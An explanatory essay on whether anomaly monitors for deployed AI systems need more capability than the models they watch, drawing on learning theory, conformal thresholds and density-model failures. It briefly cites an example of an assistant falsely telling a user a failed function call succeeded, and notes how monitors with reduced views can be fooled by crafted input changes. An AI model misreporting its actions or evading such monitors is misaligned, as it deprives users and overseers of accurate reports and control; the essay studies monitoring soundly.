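# Must an input anomaly monitor be more capable than the AI system it watches?

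## What an input anomaly monitor does and what "more capable" can mean

An input anomaly monitor is a program that runs alongside a deployed AI system (the watched model), scores how much each input differs from the expected ones, and raises a flag when a score passes a threshold. Developers want such monitors because a trained model will return an answer to almost any input. As Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. The label doesn't show that the photograph contains neither animal. If a monitor must be more capable than the model it watches, then the strongest model of any generation has no adequate monitor, since nothing stronger exists. Whether a monitor must be more capable depends a good deal on what "capable"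 means.

Testing an AI system before release doesn't remove the need for monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that developers mostly run pre-release evaluations in controlled settings, which cannot account for the variety of real use. The report lists detecting drift (inputs or behavior moving away from what the developers tested) as an open challenge and describes the terminology of drift detection as still immature.

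The terminology is inconsistent. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count five neighboring research areas (anomaly, novelty, outlier and out-of-distribution detection, plus open set recognition) that developed in isolation with much the same aims and slightly different definitions. Here, an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a different source than the training inputs, and an in-distribution input is one that comes from the same source. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) describe a monitor that must decide whether the distribution p that produced the training inputs is the same as the distribution q that produced one new input. They concede that this task looks ill-posed, because a single sample gives so little information about q. Anyone who serves a model to strangers over the internet nonetheless faces this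 problem, since each stranger may send only one request.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The monitor receives an input x and computes a number S(x), where higher means stranger. In some designs it also receives the watched model's outputs or internal activations. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the vector of activations a network computes from the input (its representation) lies from the mean of the training vectors, scaled by their spread in each direction. For text, a common score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the tokens are, on average, under a language model.

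A raw score means little until the developer picks a threshold, which they can do without any examples of anomalies. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a method. The developer chooses a tolerable false alarm rate, α, scores n normal inputs, and uses the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold. With 1,000 inputs and α at 1%, that is the 991st. A new normal input is equally likely to land at any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and only the top ten are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is just under 1%. This works for any score, provided that the new normal inputs come from the same source as the original 1,000 and that the developer didn't use those 1,000 to train the monitor.

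The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as Bates, Candès and colleagues explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021). A developer has just one set, and an unlucky one gives too many false alarms for as long as it stays in use. More calibration data reduces the problem. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 10% target, the true false alarm rate typically falls between 8% and 12%.

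Setting the threshold therefore takes little compute, however large the watched model is. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and even a monitor that output random numbers would satisfy it. Any capability a monitor needs is for computing the score.

Two rates describe a monitor at a fixed threshold. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags. Recall is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag. Researchers often prefer a summary over all thresholds, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform badly at a low false positive rate. If every anomaly scores above exactly 90% of normal inputs, the AUROC is 0.9, but recall is zero at a false positive rate of 1%.

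Rarity makes things worse. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) tested detectors with one anomaly for every five normal inputs, and deployed systems may well see far fewer. Take a million inputs of which 1,000 are anomalous, a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 50%. The monitor raises 500 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about one flag in 21 is real. (A warning for anyone who goes to the literature: *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for these detectors, treats normal inputs as the positive class. Its "false positives" are therefore missed anomalies, where most people would expect false alarms.)

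### Strange inputs, unsafe inputs and shifted batches

An anomaly monitor checks whether an input is unlike what it has seen before, whereas a guard model is a classifier trained on labelled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. In one of its examples, the training conversations include function calls (requests by the assistant to run an outside program), all of which succeed, and every such conversation is labelled "safe". In deployment, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model lets this through because it has seen only harmless function calls, but the anomaly monitor flags it because the error message is new.

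An anomaly monitor can just as easily make the opposite mistake and flag harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili. Their guard model alone flagged none of them, but the same model combined with a Mahalanobis monitor flagged 98.4%, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

Choi and colleagues object to training a classifier on examples of anomalies as a way around these problems, because the developer would have to specify the anomalies in advance. They consider this hopeless when anomalies are very rare or when an adversary is inventing them.

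Some monitors judge a batch of inputs instead of one at a time. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) test whether a sample of deployed inputs and a sample of training inputs could have come from the same distribution. This detects changes that no single input would reveal. Suppose developers calibrate a medical model on equal numbers of infant and adult scans, but only 5% of the patients in the clinic are infants. Every scan is of a familiar kind, and only the proportions have changed. However, a batch test can't identify which input is out of distribution, and it has to wait for a batch to accumulate.

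Adding up single-input scores is also an unreliable way to test a batch. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's combination test, a standard way of pooling the scores, raises too many false alarms when all the scores rely on one calibration set. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5% and a large batch three times the size of the calibration set, the real rate is 20.5%.

### Four senses of "more capable"

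Saying that a monitor must be more capable than the model it watches could mean that it needs more training data, more parameters, or more computation per input. These are the easiest senses to measure, and the ones people tend to have in mind when they call one model stronger than another.

They could mean knowledge, or which features of the input the monitor can compute. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The training task didn't require a feature that separates cats from dogs, so the network hadn't learned one, and its representations of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats. A Mahalanobis monitor built on those representations detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Larger models and more data add knowledge, but slowly. Among twelve models given a hard test with new classes of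 object, even the largest, which was pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% that Li and colleagues attribute to features that don't distinguish the new images from the old.

The remaining sense is access, meaning how much of the watched model the monitor can observe. One monitor may get only the raw input, another the model's output probabilities, and another its internal activations. Access can substitute for size, since a monitor that reads activations uses features the watched model has already computed and may itself consist of little more than a mean and a table of covariances. But such a monitor can't recover information the model discarded on the way to its answer, which is the reason Choi and colleagues give for building monitors independently of the model.

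### The argument for yes and the argument for no

Choi and colleagues have a contrived example that makes the case for yes about as cleanly as anyone could. Imagine an image classifier that solves its task perfectly by looking at the first pixel and discarding the rest. It will then give confident answers on any collection of images whose first pixels have the usual statistics, including collections of pure static. To catch the static, a monitor has to take in the whole image. Choi and colleagues use the example to argue for density models, which assign every possible input a likelihood, that is, its probability or probability density under the training distribution. The watched model only had to learn where its answer changes, while the density model has to learn how everything in the input varies, relevant or not. That looks like a harder job. (How many more examples it takes is a matter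 for learning theory, and density models turned out to have troubles of their own with likelihood.)

However, the argument depends on the strong assumption that the monitor should catch *every* change in the inputs. A developer may be satisfied with much less.

The argument that a monitor need not be more capable than the system it watches starts from how little the monitor has to do once it notices an anomaly. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a coffee-making robot that trained on uncluttered counters and now finds a vase in its way. Its training data leaves open whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, and no amount of reasoning about that data will settle the question. The robot only needs to notice that the counters in its training had no vases, then stop and ask for help. On this view, the monitor can be much simpler than the model, because the hard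 part is acting well in a strange situation, and the monitor leaves that to someone else.

The argument that noticing an anomaly takes less capability than responding to it is a good one, but Plaut's own experiments show its limits. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far right end learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut and his collaborators tried several anomaly detectors as triggers for asking a mentor to take over, and the more sophisticated ones did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects, probably rightly, that a small yellow object changing place is a subtler shift than the ones these detectors were developed on. Every object on the screen was familiar, so a detector could pick up the change only if it already tracked the coin's position.

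### A 20-bit example, worked both ways

Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them.

Suppose first that the watched model reads only the first bit. A table with two rows fully describes its behavior. A monitor that has to flag every possible change in the inputs needs an estimated probability for each of the 1,048,576 patterns, unless it can make assumptions about the source. A developer with 10,000 training inputs has examples of fewer than 1% of them. This monitor therefore needs far more data than the model and has to be far larger.

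The monitor can be simpler if it only has to catch harmful changes. If the right answer still depends on the first bit alone, scrambling the other 19 does no harm, and a monitor that tracks one number, how often the first bit is 1, will catch every change that can shift the mix of the model's answers. It fails only if inputs arrive for which the first bit no longer gives the right answer, like the static in the pixel example. Nobody can tell from the watched model whether such inputs can arrive, because that depends on the world.

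Suppose instead that every training input is a 20-bit string with an even number of ones, and every deployed input is one with an odd number. Within each group, all 524,288 strings are equally likely. The watched model computes whether the count is even and behaves differently when it is odd. The monitor can read any 19 of the 20 bits, but not all 20. Each pattern it might read fits one even string and one odd string, depending on the missing bit, so every pattern is as common in deployment as in training. The monitor's AUROC is therefore 0.5. A bigger monitor, more training data, or a batch of a million inputs would not help.

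Once the monitor can also read the twentieth bit, the job is trivial if it computes the right feature, which only requires going through the string and flipping a single bit of memory at every 1. A monitor that reads all 20 bits but only memorizes its training inputs does terribly. It would flag nearly every normal input as new, because 10,000 examples cover under 2% of the even strings. If the monitor is told that the rule is whether some subset of the bits contains an even number of 1s, it can use simple algebra to find the subset from about 21 examples on average. A monitor that can read the watched model's own running tally needs none of the input bits.

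Rabanser and colleagues point out that for any monitor that works from a reduced view of its inputs, many inputs produce the same view, so it is easy to construct a change in the inputs that leaves the view unchanged. They speculate that such changes may be exceedingly unlikely when nobody is trying to cause them. They offer their own method on that assumption and don't claim that it would withstand an attacker.

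## How many examples it takes to learn a density, a normal region or a class boundary

The classifier that uses a single pixel suggests that a monitor has more to learn than the model it watches, but doesn't show how much more. Learning theory can quantify the difference using sample complexity, which is the number of examples a method needs to reach a given error with high probability.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quote the advice of Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, to solve a classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2012) gives the support vector machine as a good example, because it finds a boundary between two classes without estimating the distributions that produced them. Anyone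 who knows both distributions can work out the best boundary, but the boundary alone reveals very little about the distributions. A monitor built on a density model is designed to solve the more general problem of estimating a distribution.

### The cost of estimating a density

Nobody can estimate a density from examples without assuming something about it. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (McDonald, 2017) points out that if every density is possible, an adversary can pick one on which the estimator does arbitrarily badly. The usual assumption is smoothness, measured by a number β. A β of 2 means, roughly, that the density has bounded curvature. For n examples with d coordinates each, the squared error of the best possible estimator on the worst density the assumption allows falls in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Statisticians call this the minimax rate.

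The formula comes from balancing two errors in estimating a density. One way to estimate the density at a point is to draw a box around it with sides of length h, find the share of training examples that fall inside, and divide by the box's volume. A big box blurs the density, which adds a squared error of about h^(2β). A small box holds few examples, about nh^d of them, so random variation adds a squared error of about 1/(nh^d). The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), and substituting this h into either one gives the rate. McDonald proves that a smoothed version of this method, the kernel density estimator, achieves the rate and that no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Estimation is harder in high dimensions because h^d falls quickly as h shrinks. With ten coordinates, halving the sides of the box cuts its volume to 1/1,024.

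For β = 2, the squared error falls as n^(−4/(4+d)), so halving it takes 2^(1+d/4) times as many examples, or about 11 times as many at d = 10 and about 67 million times as many at d = 100. If the developer knows the form of the density and only has to estimate a fixed set of parameters, doubling the number of examples halves the squared error in any dimension.

These are worst-case figures, and they can be absurdly large for real inputs. A 32-by-32-pixel color photograph has 3,072 coordinates, for which the formula gives a factor with 232 digits. Diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, learn the gradient of the log density instead of the density, but *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing* (2024) finds that the number of examples needed in the worst case still grows exponentially with dimension. Image generators work anyway, so real photographs must be far from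 the worst case. One likely reason is that they lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, which McDonald calls a natural assumption for high-dimensional data. Extra smoothness would also help. At d = 100, raising β from 2 to 50 cuts the factor from 67 million to 4, but a developer can't easily check that a real density is that smooth.

### Classification in high dimensions

The density estimator that needed those 67 million examples had to work for any smooth density, so it should be compared with a classifier that has to work for any smooth relationship between inputs and labels, rather than with a straight-line fit.

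Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, describe that case. They assume that the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input, with smoothness β. The excess error, which is how much more often a learned classifier errs than the ideal one, then falls as n^(−β/(2β+d)), and in general no method can do better. The *unsquared* error of a density estimate falls at the same rate. With β = 2, halving either error takes 128 times as much data at d = 10 and about 4.5 quadrillion times as much at d = 100. On these assumptions, a classifier learns no faster than a density estimator.

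Learning a class boundary can take fewer examples than learning a density when the only assumption is about the boundary. If the region that belongs to one label has a smooth enough outline, the excess error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension, so four times the data is enough to halve it. Audibert and Tsybakov warn that it is "not quite legitimate" to compare this rate with the slower one, since the two assumptions allow different sets of problems. The warning is fair, but the difference in assumptions is also why the watched model can have an advantage over the monitor. A simple boundary can occur with any distribution of inputs, including one too jagged to estimate, so it helps the watched model but not a density model.

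### A Gaussian and a straight line

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) states the known result that learning a d-dimensional Gaussian to within ε in total variation distance takes on the order of d²/ε² examples. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

The number of examples needed to learn a class boundary depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can't do the same for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of linear boundaries is d + 1. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues,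 2020) proves that when some linear boundary classifies every input correctly, a support vector machine needs order d/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε, and that no method needs fewer. When the labels are noisy, getting within ε of the best linear boundary's error rate takes order d/ε² examples.

*Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) analyzes how the number of examples needed depends on τ, the error of the best available classifier. Ignoring logarithms, the number is about τd/ε² + d/ε. With 100 dimensions, an ε of 1% and a best classifier that errs 5% of the time, that comes to 60,000 examples, compared with 10,000 without noise and a million by the cruder formula.

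The table leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios mean much.

| What the learner has to find | Order of examples | With d = 100 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear boundary, no label noise | d/ε | 1,000 |
| Linear boundary, label noise | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Gaussian, covariance already known | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Gaussian, mean and covariance unknown | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Quadratic boundary, label noise | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |

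The Gaussian needs more examples than a linear boundary because it must also learn the covariance, which describes how the coordinates vary together. With 100 coordinates, the covariance has 5,050 distinct entries, while a linear boundary has 101 numbers in all. *Learning Sparse Fixed-Structure Gaussian Bayesian Networks* (2021) shows that order d/ε² examples are necessary if the coordinates are independent, and order dk/ε² if each coordinate can depend directly on up to k others. A linear boundary with noise also needs order d/ε².

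Learning a boundary can take as many examples as learning a density, as the last row of the table shows. If two classes are Gaussian with different covariances, the best boundary between them is a quadratic surface. Quadratic surfaces in 100 dimensions have a VC dimension of 5,151, so learning that boundary takes about as many examples as learning the Gaussian. The watched model needs less data than the monitor when its task is simpler than the distribution of its inputs, which is often but not always the case.

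### A density model that needs fewer examples

Ng and Jordan found a case with the opposite result. They compared logistic regression and naive Bayes, which both produce a linear boundary. Logistic regression fits the boundary directly, while naive Bayes is generative, meaning that it models the inputs of each class. It estimates how often each feature takes each value within a class and multiplies these frequencies together as though the features were independent.

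With d features, logistic regression needs order d examples to get close to its final error. Naive Bayes can need only order log d. Each frequency is a single number, which a modest sample pins down well, and getting all 2d frequencies right at once adds only a logarithmic factor. Going from a thousand features to a million therefore multiplies the need for examples by a thousand for logistic regression and by two for naive Bayes. (The result has conditions. In the simplest case, a fair share of the features must carry information about the class, and the features must really be independent within each class.)

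With plentiful training data, naive Bayes usually has a higher error than logistic regression, so the better choice depends on how much data there is. Ng and Jordan compared the two methods on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test examples. They report strong support for the prediction that naive Bayes tends to be more accurate while data is scarce and that logistic regression tends to catch up or overtake it as data grows.

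This refutes the general claim that a model of the inputs always needs more data than a model of the boundary. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants a monitor that learns from few examples, because naive Bayes does so only by ignoring the dependencies between features. In the 20-bit example, where normal strings have an even number of ones, each bit on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so naive Bayes would assign odd strings the same likelihood as even ones and detect nothing.

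### Turning the normal region into a class boundary

A monitor that only raises flags needs the region where the density exceeds some threshold, not the density at every point. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that finding this region is a classification problem.

Their method starts with a known reference distribution, µ. Let h(x) be the density of the normal inputs relative to µ, so that h(x) = 2 means that normal inputs are twice as concentrated around x as reference inputs are. An input is anomalous if h(x) is at or below a threshold ρ. The developer labels the training inputs "normal", draws artificial inputs from µ, labels those "reference", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. In training, the developer gives the normal inputs a total weight of 1/(1+ρ) and the reference inputs a total weight of ρ/(1+ρ). By Bayes' rule,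 the probability that an input at x is labeled "normal" is then h(x)/(h(x)+ρ). This is more than one half exactly when h(x) is more than ρ, so the ideal classifier's boundary is the edge of the normal region.

Suppose ρ is 0.1. Where normal inputs are twice as concentrated as reference inputs, the probability is 2/2.1, or about 95%, and the monitor does not flag the input. Where they are a twentieth as concentrated, the probability is 0.05/0.15, or one third, and the monitor flags it.

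The developer can draw as many reference inputs as they like, so normal inputs are the only scarce data. The number needed depends on the shapes the classifier can choose from, as in any classification problem. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the optimal number as of order V/ε² for a class of VC dimension V when the labels are noisy. The labels here are always somewhat noisy, because some reference inputs land in the normal region. If the normal region is a box in 100 dimensions, V is 200, and an ε of 0.1 takes on the order of 20,000 examples, compared with a million for the full Gaussian.

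Classifiers learn faster when few inputs have label probabilities close to 50%. Steinwart and colleagues prove that this condition carries over to anomaly detection, where it is equivalent to few inputs having a density close to ρ.

Classification can also be used to score each input by estimating only a ratio of densities, which *Change-Point Detection* treats as another application of Vapnik's principle. Estimating both densities and dividing them works badly, according to *Meta-learning for Positive-unlabeled Classification* (2024), because each density is hard to estimate and dividing can magnify the errors. A classifier can estimate the ratio directly. If it is trained on equal numbers of normal and reference inputs, and gives x a 0.9 probability of being normal, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues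 (2022) built image monitors this way, each using a single binary classifier instead of the one or two generative models that earlier ratio methods had to train.

### What a reference distribution assumes

All this depends on where the reference inputs come from. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the choice of the reference distribution µ helps define what an anomaly is, and that several popular density methods implicitly take µ to be uniform.

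Which readings look anomalous against a uniform reference depends on the scale used to record them. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are spread evenly between 1 and 100, so that no reading in that range is stranger than any other. If an engineer records the logarithm of each reading instead, the density at the top of the range becomes 100 times the density at the bottom, and the lowest readings start to look anomalous even though the sensor hasn't changed.

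Zhang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters for photographs. They compared cropped and resized pieces of the normal pictures, which keep the local texture but lose the overall content, with a collection of 80 million small images from many sources. In one test, the normal data was CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes), and the monitor had to detect pictures from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as rooms. The AUROC was 0.370 with the crops, which is worse than guessing, and 0.973 with the large collection. The crops did better when the normal data was CIFAR100, a similar set with a hundred classes, and the monitor had to detect photographs of house numbers. In that test, the AUROC was 0.982 with the crops and 0.879 with the large collection.

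A reference can also be too easy to distinguish from normal data. If the reference inputs are pure static, a classifier can separate them from photographs by a trivial feature such as noise level, and learn almost nothing about what normal photographs have in common. Zhang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem, known as the density-chasm problem, when they added noise only to the reference images. They fixed it by adding the same noise to the normal images.

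A developer who picks a reference is therefore guessing what anomalies will look like. This guess is less specific than a list of labelled anomalies, which Choi and colleagues thought hopeless to draw up. The reduction needs less normal data because it brings in outside knowledge or, in the case of the 80 million images, a great deal of outside data.

### Learning from normal examples alone

If the developer won't guess, the monitor has to learn the normal region from normal examples alone. Learning theorists call this positive-only learning and have studied it since the 1980s, with mostly discouraging results. Natarajan showed in 1987 that even half-planes, the regions on one side of a straight line, cannot be learned this way. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) summarizes the early work as showing that almost no interesting class is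 learnable from positive examples alone.

A small construction shows why a monitor can't reliably learn a half-plane from normal examples alone. Put a million points on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so let the normal region be a half-plane that contains every point except one. In deployment, half of the inputs are that abnormal point, and the other half are spread evenly over the normal points. After training on 1,000 normal examples, the monitor can't tell which of the roughly 999,000 unseen points is abnormal. If it accepts them all, it is wrong on the abnormal half of the inputs, and if it flags them all, it is wrong on nearly all of the normal half. Any policy in between also averages about 50% error, and more training examples don't help if the number of points on the circle grows to match. With labelled examples of both kinds, the problem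 would be trivial, because the abnormal point would make up about half of them.

A monitor can safely accept only the inputs that lie in every candidate region containing the training examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, call this set the closure of the sample. For half-planes, the closure is the sample's convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the examples. If the examples are 1,000 points on a circle, their hull contains no other point on that circle. For boxes with sides parallel to the axes, the closure is the smallest box around the sample, which quickly fills out the true region as examples are added.

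In general, a class of regions is learnable from normal examples alone exactly when the shapes formed by intersecting its members have finite VC dimension. Boxes are learnable this way because intersections of boxes are also boxes, which have finite VC dimension. Half-planes are not, because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, and the VC dimension of those is infinite.

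That result lets the monitor accept a region of any shape. The theory is much stranger when the region must belong to the original class. Natarajan conjectured a condition for this version of the problem, but Ben-David and colleagues refuted it and found the correct condition for learners that may use random choices. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) then constructed a class of VC dimension two for which the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a deterministic learner exists. A developer can probably ignore these results, because a monitor's region doesn't need to have a particular shape.

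Developers can use Lee and colleagues' result on how good a reference has to be. In its simplest form, the condition is that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely in deployment as in the reference. If the reference is an even mixture of real deployment traffic and arbitrary inputs, σ is one half. Under this condition, every class of finite VC dimension V is learnable with order V/(εσ)² normal examples and as many reference inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the circle example, the abnormal point would appear repeatedly in such a reference but never in the normal sample, so a learner could identify it.

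The number of examples grows quickly as the reference gets worse. If deployment traffic makes up only 1% of the reference, σ is 0.01 and the count is 2,500 times as high as for the even mixture. And if some kind of anomaly never appears in the reference at all, the guarantee lapses. A developer could use last month's unlabelled traffic as the reference, but it won't cover a kind of input that first arrives next month. (A classifier that may decline to answer needs a different sort of sample, and its guarantees are a separate matter.)

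### Testing a batch takes fewer examples than learning a distribution

A monitor that judges batches of inputs can work with many fewer examples. Suppose every input falls into one of k categories and the developer knows how often each category should occur. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines identity testing as deciding whether a set of samples comes from the known distribution or from one at a total variation distance of at least ε from it.

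Learning an unknown distribution over k categories takes order k/ε² samples. *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015) proves that testing whether it matches any given known distribution takes only order √k/ε². For the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits and an ε of 0.1, learning takes about 105 million samples and testing about 100,000.

The monitor can use fewer examples by counting pairs of inputs that match. Suppose all the strings should be equally likely, but the deployed inputs come from a random half of them. After 10,000 inputs, the monitor has seen under 1% of the strings and can't tell which half is in use. But those inputs form about 50 million pairs, of which about 48 should match if all the strings are equally likely and about 95 if only half are in use. The monitor can therefore detect that something is wrong without learning the new distribution, and if someone supplies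 the old one, it doesn't have to learn much of that either.

If the monitor has only samples of the normal inputs, testing takes more samples. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a test whose requirement in the 20-bit case works out to roughly 220,000 samples from each source, still far fewer than learning the distribution would take.

Like any batch test, though, this one can't pick out a bad input, so a batch with one disastrous request among 100,000 ordinary ones passes. The test also assumes that all the samples come from one source. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) covers the case where each sample comes from its own distribution and the test concerns the average of those distributions. With one sample from each, every test needs at least on the order of k samples, so the entire reduction in sample size disappears, but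 it returns with two samples from each. A service whose users each send one request is in the one-sample case, at least if those users differ from each other.

*Remember the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) proves that, for continuous inputs, even testing whether a sample fits a given smooth density requires far more data as the dimension grows.

### Examples are not parameters

How much data a monitor needs depends on what the developer asks it to produce. Estimating a density accurately can take impractically many examples if the only assumption is that the density is smooth. Learning a normal region takes about as many examples as training an ordinary classifier, provided the region has a simple shape and there is a good reference to compare against.

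These sample counts don't determine how large a model must be, because a model with more parameters can need fewer examples. For d binary features and two classes, naive Bayes has 2d + 1 parameters and logistic regression has d + 1, but Ng and Jordan show that naive Bayes can need far fewer examples. Their result is an exception to a rule of thumb they describe, that the examples needed grow roughly in line with the number of parameters. A textbook example in the other direction is a classifier that labels a number x by the sign of sin(ax). It has one parameter, a, but infinite VC dimension, so no finite number of examples is enough to guarantee that it learns.

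An algorithm that needs few samples can still take a long time to run. The first identity tester to need only about √k samples had a running time of order k, which *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) later reduced to about √k. Lee and colleagues give a modest bound on the samples needed for positive-only learning, but the running time of their efficient algorithm typically grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and for a broad family of algorithms this is unavoidable.

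The theorems also compare a monitor with a classifier that learned its one task from as few examples as possible, whereas developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of text to do many things. A monitor could therefore need a thousand times more data than that classifier and still need far less than the language model it watches.

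## The image model that rated house numbers as more likely than its own training photographs

Counting the examples needed to estimate a density assumes that a monitor could use the estimate. In 1994, Christopher Bishop suggested training a density model on the same inputs as a classifier and having the system decline to answer whenever the likelihood of a new input was too low. The classifier probably saw few similar training examples, so its answer would deserve little trust. Researchers were still recommending this in 2017, by which time neural density models could generate convincing pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether those models could be used as Bishop had proposed.

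### Glow, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The experiments mostly used Glow, a type of density model called a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image into a vector of the same length through reversible steps, and training adjusts the steps until the vectors look like draws from a standard Gaussian. The likelihood of an image is the Gaussian density of its vector times a volume factor, which measures how much the network stretches the space around that image.

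Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show animals and vehicles, and then tested it on images of house numbers from SVHN, which were not in its training data. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits per coordinate needed to encode an image using the model, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The training photographs averaged 3.386 bits, held-out CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, and the house numbers 2.389.

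The gap of 1.075 bits per coordinate adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 coordinates, so a typical house number is around 10⁹⁹⁴ times as likely under the model as a typical held-out photograph. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with its own flow, and using low likelihood to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.063. Using high likelihood instead would have given 0.937.

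Other pairs of datasets gave the same result. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST (small gray pictures of clothing) averaged 2.958 bits on held-out clothing and 1.833 on MNIST (handwritten digits), which means it gave the digits a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Both failed on the clothing and CIFAR-10 tests. Choi and colleagues independently found the same failures. In the reverse test, however, a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood.

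Several simple explanations failed when tested. Averaging five separately trained Glows changed almost nothing, so the result didn't come from one unlucky training run. House numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. The volume factor accounted for the house numbers' advantage in the original Glow, but a version with the same volume factor for every image also rated them as more likely.

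For that simpler version, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the gap. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the variance is 11% to 21% lower for the house numbers, depending on the color channel. Given this difference, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for house numbers whatever the model's parameters are. It also predicts that fading any image toward gray will raise its likelihood, which they confirmed. Images of a single flat color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits.

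### The typical set

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns very high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generates one. High-dimensional distributions often behave this way. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions peaks at the center. A sample's squared distance from the center is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000, and nearly every sample lies within a unit or two of radius √1,000, or 31.6. The density at the center is e⁵⁰⁰ (about 10²¹⁷) times the density at that radius, but so little volume lies near the center that samples never land there.

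Information theorists call the region where samples land the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that house numbers lie outside the model's typical set, in a region of high density but tiny total probability. If so, a monitor should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Their test averages the log likelihood over a batch of inputs and measures how far this is from the training average. They set the threshold by measuring this distance for many batches of the same size drawn from held-out normal images.

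With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten. It did much worse on other data:

- The test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar, even with 150 images in each.
- A Glow trained on faces gave CIFAR photographs an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces had, so no threshold could have worked.
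- A PixelCNN trained on clothing flagged 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts. A Glow trained on the same clothing flagged all of them.

Testing inputs in batches of ten also makes anomalies easier to detect than they would be in practice. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are entirely normal or entirely anomalous.

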